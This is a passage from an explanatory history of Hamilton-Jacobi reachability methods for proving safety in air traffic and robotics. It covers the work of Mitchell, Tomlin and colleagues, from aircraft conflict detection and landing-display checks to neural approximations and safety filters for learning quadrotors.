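The 1998 paper assumed that the value of the game is the same whichever player chooses first. The later papers dropped this assumption and let the disturbance respond to the control's current move. Its response cannot depend on future moves, so if two plans for the control are identical for the first minute, the disturbance must respond identically to both during that minute. Game theorists call this way of responding a nonanticipative strategy.

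The order in which the players pick their inputs matters when the effects of the two inputs depend on each other. Suppose each player picks 1 or −1, and the distance to danger changes at a rate equal to the product of the two numbers. Whoever picks second decides the sign of that rate, so if the disturbance picks second, the distance always shrinks.

In a real system, both sides would probably respond only to the current state, but Mitchell and colleagues explained that this case is harder to turn into an equation. Letting the disturbance move second gives it at least as much information, so the exact solution may label a safe state unsafe but never an unsafe state safe. The CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in its guide to these calculations that the disturbance gains no advantage from moving second when its effect and the control's are added together.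 This is true of the turning game, where each aircraft's turn rate appears in a separate term.

Caution has another drawback when the disturbance represents something unknown but steady, such as an aircraft's weight. The calculation allows the weight to change from moment to moment to whatever value is worst, which Mitchell and colleagues warned can be excessively pessimistic.

### Checking the software

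Solving an exact equation on a computer can introduce errors. The turning game was a good test of accuracy because it is Merz's game of two identical cars, which can be solved by formula. Mitchell and colleagues reproduced Merz's solution, adapted it to place the aircraft being chased at the centre, and compared their program's boundary with about 240,000 points calculated from the formula. The average error was less than 3 percent of the distance between grid points, and the largest was about equal to that distance.

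The errors could go in either direction, so the program might label a slightly unsafe state as safe. When Mitchell and Tomlin used a finer grid for the turning game in their earlier work, part of the unsafe set extended further, into states that the coarser grid had missed. A user who wants a strict guarantee therefore has to add a margin for numerical error, and in 2005 there was no proven way to choose one for the level set method. Methods based on viability theory, a related branch of mathematics, could guarantee the direction of the error but followed the boundary less precisely on the same grid.

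The 2005 paper also summarised a trial on recorded flights. The group calculated unsafe sets in advance for realistic speeds and turn rates, then checked about 1,600 examples from the Oakland control centre, which handles northern California and Nevada. They reported that the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. This result is encouraging evidence that the method can detect conflicts between pairs of aircraft at high altitude, but the trial did not test whether pilots could safely follow the method's instructions.

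### The limit on dimensions

The grid's main weakness is its size. With 100 points along each axis, a grid has a million points in three dimensions, 100 million in four and a trillion in six. Storing one 8-byte number at each point would take 8 megabytes in three dimensions and 8 terabytes in six. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so doubling the number of points along each axis in three dimensions multiplies the work by about 16.

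In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that users could work interactively with systems of up to three dimensions, and that four or five dimensions were slow but feasible on computers with enough memory. This is a severe limit for air traffic because, even with speeds fixed and altitude ignored, two aircraft need three coordinates, three need six and four need nine.

Faster computers have raised the limit only slightly. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, put the limit at about six dimensions on standard hardware. Their example was a car on a race track, with two coordinates for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. It needed about 159 million grid points, even with only 13 values for speed and 17 for turn rate. For systems this small, they still considered the grid to be the closest practical approximation to the true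 safe set.

### Ways around the limit

One early response was to store projections of the unsafe set in several lower-dimensional spaces instead of storing the whole set. The largest set that fits all the projections contains the true unsafe set, so the guarantee still holds. But the reconstructed set may be so large that it leaves the system little of the state space to operate in. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues were still working out which systems the method would suit.

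Other methods split the system itself. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial by Bansal, Chen, Tomlin and colleagues, described a way to calculate exact unsafe sets for systems made of suitable smaller parts, even when the parts share some states or inputs. The method handled six- and ten-dimensional models of small drones. Most systems can't be divided this way, but researchers can still analyze each part separately by treating the states that connect it to the others as disturbances. This keeps the guarantee but makes the answer more cautious, because the calculation lets those states take their worst values even if they never would in the real system.

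The tutorial also covered the Hopf formula, which needs no grid. It gives the value at any single state by solving an optimisation problem, but the version described works only for linear systems, so it does not apply to a turning aircraft. For several vehicles, researchers had calculated unsafe sets for each pair and added logic to coordinate the vehicles. With this method they proved safety for three vehicles, which a direct calculation could not do, and ran a simulation with eight.

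Neural networks have extended the calculations the furthest, but they have also weakened the guarantee the most. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a network that takes a state and a time and returns the value. Training adjusts the network until it roughly satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at randomly sampled points. This avoids an exponentially growing grid, but difficult problems still require a lot of data. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach has particular difficulty with high-dimensional systems that have complex motion and constraints.

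Later methods handle much larger problems. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, reported accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a safety system that worked directly from more than 16,000 sensor inputs and avoided collisions on a physical model racing car. These results measure performance but do not prove that the network has found every unsafe state.

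A trained network never satisfies the equation perfectly. Errors in one direction label safe states unsafe, which is merely inconvenient, but errors in the other label unsafe states safe. DeepReach's training penalises both equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) changed the training to favour caution. Their method aims for a value slightly below the true one, by a margin *ε*, and adds a penalty to stop the network from declaring everything unsafe. They proved that an exact solution of this shifted problem would miss no unsafe state, and that its value would fall short of the true one by at most *ε* times the length of the game.

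They tested the method on four systems, from the two-aircraft turning game to a 13-dimensional drone model. It missed fewer unsafe states and allowed fewer collisions than DeepReach and a more recent method. The trained network still only approximates the exact solution. If its worst error in satisfying the equation were known, enlarging its unsafe set by a corresponding margin would restore the full guarantee. But a program can check the error at only finitely many points, so any estimate of the worst error holds only with some probability.

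## Use in aviation and in systems that learn, 2001–2026

A grid of three or four dimensions has too few dimensions to model many aircraft at once, but it can handle one aircraft landing or two aircraft on neighbouring runways. Tomlin worked on both problems at Stanford, where she joined the faculty in 1998.

### Landing and going around

An airliner about to touch down may have to abandon the landing, for instance because a vehicle is on the runway. The pilot then presses a button that starts a go-around, in which the aircraft speeds up and climbs away. Confusion about the go-around mode can be fatal. In 1994 the crew of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya triggered it by accident, and the aircraft crashed.

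Tomlin's group began in 2001 with an automatic landing system for a DC-9-30, treating each wing-flap setting as a mode. Extending the flaps increases lift, which lets the aircraft fly more slowly. The group then added the go-around and worked with Asaf Degani of NASA Ames on the cockpit display. In *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues asked whether the display of a large jet gives the pilot enough information to land or go around safely. An Ames grant paid for part of the research. Degani and Michael Heymann, who had also written on pilots and automation with George Meyer, developed the method for checking the display.

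In the model, the aircraft makes its final descent with the flaps at 30 and the engines idling. Pressing the go-around button moves the flaps to 20 and sets full thrust. Each mode has its own limits on speed, climb angle and the angle of the wings to the airflow. At touchdown, the aircraft must also sink no faster than 1.8 metres per second, to protect the landing gear, and have its nose no more than 12.9 degrees up, to keep the tail off the runway.

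The permitted speeds are 108 to 170 knots in the final descent and 124 to 190 knots in the go-around. An aircraft descending at 115 knots is within the landing limits, but if the pilot presses the button, the flaps move and the aircraft is immediately 9 knots too slow for the go-around.

An aircraft that is within its limits now may not stay within them, so Oishi and colleagues calculated a safe set for each mode. Where the two sets overlap, the aircraft can safely land or go around. In the rest of the landing set, it can safely land but not go around.

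The autopilot can apply the right control at the boundary of a safe set, but the pilot decides when to press the button. If the display looks the same in both parts of the landing set, the pilot cannot tell which of two outcomes a press will have. Degani and Heymann's method checks for such ambiguities by reducing the aircraft and its display to finite-state machines and stepping through them together. It detects when the aircraft becomes unsafe while the display indicates otherwise, and when one machine makes a change that the other cannot follow. One remedy would be an indicator that shows whether a safe go-around is still available.

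The calculation includes a control but no disturbance, so it does not account for gusts of wind. In a follow-up paper, *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) applied the same reasoning to the design of simplified displays.

### Parallel runways

Airports can land more aircraft if pairs approach parallel runways together. But when the runways are only 750 feet apart, an aircraft that drifts off course can reach the other's path within seconds. In *Computing provably safe aircraft to aircraft spacing for closely spaced parallel approaches*, Teo and Tomlin (2000) treated the straying aircraft as a pursuer and calculated how far ahead of it or behind it the other must fly to avoid a loss of separation, which they defined as coming within 500 feet.

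After a short delay, the threatened aircraft makes a fixed escape manoeuvre, a climbing turn through 45 degrees. Only the straying aircraft has choices to make, and Teo and Tomlin could write its worst moves as formulas. Because the formulas removed the need to fill a grid, their program could recalculate the unsafe set about twice a second during an approach. From some positions, the straying aircraft can cause a conflict soonest by turning away first and then swerving back, rather than by turning straight towards the other aircraft.

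The spacing also has to allow for an aircraft's normal wandering, or the system would repeatedly trigger needless escapes. Teo and Tomlin took their figures for this from 27 test approaches by a light aircraft. With a conventional needle instrument, 95 percent of the sideways deviations were within 129 feet. With a display that drew the approach path as a tunnel, they were within 32 feet. For two light aircraft flying at about 100 knots to runways 750 feet apart, the required spacing with the needle was about 1,500 feet, or nine seconds of flight. The tunnel display reduced this only slightly, but it made a significant difference when the runways were 1,700 feet apart.

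Teo and Tomlin then simulated 16 approaches by Boeing 747s, starting 1,191 feet apart. They used eight scripts, which included sharp turns, slow drifts and a normal approach, and ran each once with the threatened aircraft in front and once with it behind. The two aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other. The simulations did not include a search for the worst blunder, so the guarantee depends on the calculation. It covers the aircraft only through the escape turn, after which Teo and Tomlin assumed that they would remain safe.

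### Flight tests

Stanford's DragonFly programme put the escape system on two automated aircraft with 10-foot wingspans. *Automated multiple UAV flight* (Teo, Jang and Tomlin, 2004) reports that the two aircraft began flying parallel approaches in June 2003. One deliberately strayed into the other's path, and the other escaped automatically, using a manoeuvre that depended on their relative positions. In June 2004 the group flew its software on a Boeing test platform made up of an F-15 and a T-33 jet.

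Waydo, Hauser and colleagues used the same combination of aircraft in *UAV as a Reliable Wingman*. They flew an autonomous T-33 in formation with a piloted F-15 and tested what happened when the two lost their high-speed data link. The Boeing flights were research demonstrations. They showed that the calculation was fast enough to use in the air, but a few staged blunders are not enough to establish how often an escape would fail in service.

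The group later tested collision avoidance on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, in an experiment where pilots were instructed to make the vehicles collide. Tomlin (2015) described the experiment in a talk at NASA Ames, *Hybrid Systems in Human-Centered Automation*.

She also described a quadrotor that performed a backflip. The analysis behind it used the same mathematics with the goal reversed. A capture set contains the states from which the control can force the system into a desired set, whatever the disturbance. The flip has three modes: a burst of thrust to start the rotation, a drift and a recovery. The group worked backwards from level flight. They calculated the capture set for the recovery, checked that the drift would always end inside it, and then did the same for the burst. A separate calculation of vertical motion ensured that the quadrotor started high enough to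 avoid the ground. Ding, Sastry and colleagues proposed a similar analysis for refuelling drones in mid-air, which also involves a fixed sequence of manoeuvres.

### Later air traffic work with NASA

By 2015 the group was working with NASA on collision avoidance for drones, and with NASA's Armstrong flight research centre on a forced-landing system. Tomlin estimated that if each person in a city of two million ordered a drone delivery every two months, there would be about 35,000 deliveries a day. If each took half an hour, up to 1,000 drones would be in the air at once.

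A direct calculation for so many vehicles is infeasible. In *Reachability-Based Safety and Goal Satisfaction of Unmanned Aerial Platoons on Air Highways* (2016), Chen, Hu, Tomlin and colleagues proposed that drones fly in platoons along set routes. A leader chooses the speed and path, followers keep a safe distance, and a faulty drone leaves the platoon. The method guarantees safety whenever a drone changes mode. With all the drones in one altitude range, it also handles one safety breach per vehicle, but multiple breaches require additional ranges. The scheme revived the platoons of Berkeley's automated highway project and the fixed lanes that free flight was meant to eliminate. It was tested only in simulation.

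The group also studied human controllers. Such experiments usually rely on retired controllers, who are scarce, or students, who get bored, so the group released Contrails, an Android game in which players direct air traffic. By October 2012 people had played it 63,583 times, whereas a typical laboratory study that Tomlin cited had 28 participants and 168 trials. The players' moves fell into clusters, which suggested that people choose from a small set of standard manoeuvres, as a hybrid model assumes. Professional controllers may not behave the same way.

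### What reached service

None of the published accounts of these projects reports routine use by airlines or air traffic controllers. Ames's own approach, which started from accurate predictions of each aircraft's path, was more successful. In *A Perspective on NASA Ames Air Traffic Management Research*, Schroeder, who had supervised most of the research he described, credited this approach with laying the foundation for research on automatic separation and traffic flow. He also wrote that many of Ames's applications were in use across the national airspace.

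The FAA developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, without using the Berkeley method. The table of scores in ACAS X is also computed backwards in time, but using probabilities instead of a worst case.

Where Platzer's group found that an early version's advice conflicted with the group's theorem, the proof does not show that the advice is safe. This does not necessarily make a collision likely, since the dangerous move by the other aircraft may be very rare. Flight testing has continued on other versions. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on tests of the helicopter version that NASA completed in October 2023 with two crewed aircraft.

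Free flight in the form the Berkeley group wanted has not arrived, and in 2026 controllers still separate American airliners. New cockpit tools have a narrower purpose. SpaceWar's *Flight tests of air traffic tool complete* described NASA trials of Flight Deck Interval Management, which gives pilots precise spacing information as they approach a busy airport. Three jets tested it together on 18 days over Washington state. It helps pilots keep a set distance from another aircraft but does not let them choose their route.

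Airborne separation matters most for drones, which have no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous Detect-and-Avoid Capabilities Demonstrated with Expanded Flight Tests* (2026) reported on drones that detect and avoid other aircraft using only onboard equipment. It also described draft FAA rules that would let drones up to 1,320 pounds routinely fly beyond their operators' sight.

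Tomlin's awards recognise her aviation research but do not identify a system in service that uses it. The MacArthur Foundation gave her a fellowship in 2006, praising her "practical algorithms for determining when unsafe conditions may arise". In 2017 the engineering society IEEE gave her its Transportation Technologies Award for work on air transportation, including "collision avoidance protocol design and avionics safety verification".

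### Learning inside the safe set

The method's least restrictive control carried over directly to robots that learn. A robot learning by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and some of them may wreck it. Earlier experimenters had kept a trained pilot on standby or put a net around the robot. The safe set offers a more general solution. The learning program can take any action while the robot is inside the set, and a safety controller takes over at the boundary.

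In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tried this on a quadrotor learning to follow a changing target height close to the ground. The learning program adjusted its control rule after each attempt to improve the result. In the run that Tomlin showed at Ames, the quadrotor first dropped, and the safety controller caught it. It soon began experimenting, and after about a minute it could roughly follow the target. Fisac and colleagues reported that it learned a suitable rule without crashing, even though the safety calculation treated it as a single point with mass.

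The advantage of this arrangement is that the proof holds for any learning program, even a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the safety controller can always override it. The proof also relies on assumed bounds on the disturbance, which here stands for everything the model leaves out.

### When the bounds are wrong

Suppose a quadrotor is descending at 2 metres per second. Its motors can slow the descent by 3 metres per second every second, and the designer assumes that unmodelled forces take away at most 1 of those 3. The quadrotor then needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, so the safety controller takes over at a height of 1 metre. If a fan overhead takes away 2 instead, the quadrotor needs 2 metres to stop. The safety controller still takes over at 1 metre, as designed, and the quadrotor hits the ground at about 1.4 metres per second.

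Assuming very large disturbances would prevent this, but it would also shrink the safe set and leave the learning program little room to experiment. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimated the bounds from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from scattered measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. In the example, if the data showed that unmodelled forces took away at most 0.5, the stopping distance would fall to 0.8 metres and the safe set would grow.

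New bounds require a new safe set, which takes time to calculate. Meanwhile, the system keeps comparing its measurements with the current bounds, and the safety controller takes over early if they start to look unreliable. Fisac and colleagues proved that a disturbance inside its bounds by a margin *m* will stay inside them for at least

Δ*t* = *m* / ((*L*₁ + *L*₂)*C*).

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ limit how sharply the disturbance and its bounds can vary from one state to another, and *C* is the fastest rate at which the state can change. In consistent units, a margin of 0.4, an *L*₁ + *L*₂ of 2 and a *C* of 1 would give at least 0.2 seconds of warning.

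The researchers tested this by turning on a fan that the quadrotor had never encountered. With the check running, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed region. Without the check, it could hit the ground even while following a safety rule designed for the worst case.

After this repair, the method guarantees safety with high probability, provided the statistical model is sound, rather than against every disturbance within fixed bounds, as the original did. The theory also assumes that the disturbance is a fixed function of the quadrotor's state. Turning on a fan mid-flight changes that function, so the fan test is evidence that the check works in practice in a case the theory does not cover.

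### Hard and soft limits

In her 2015 talk, Tomlin named safety, simplicity and the ability to adapt to new information as requirements for the growing number of drones. She calculated unsafe sets for safety and described a vehicle by a few modes for simplicity. Learning provided the ability to adapt and could improve performance, but it had to stay within limits set by the worst case.

Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) argued in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* that treating every limit as unbreakable can make a problem look impossible. For example, a helicopter's engine has temperature and torque limits that prolong its life, but a pilot making a forced landing may be right to exceed them for a few seconds.

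Their method separates hard constraints, which the system must never violate, from soft ones, which it may violate for at most a total time *Q* chosen by the user. The method finds the states from which the system can reach its goal under these constraints, whatever the disturbance. The system must also satisfy the soft constraints when it arrives. If *Q* is zero, every constraint is absolute and the result is the same as the older method's.

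The group demonstrated the method in simulations of a simple landing and an emergency descent after a loss of engine power, both in wind. The calculation must track the remaining time allowance, which adds a dimension to the grid.
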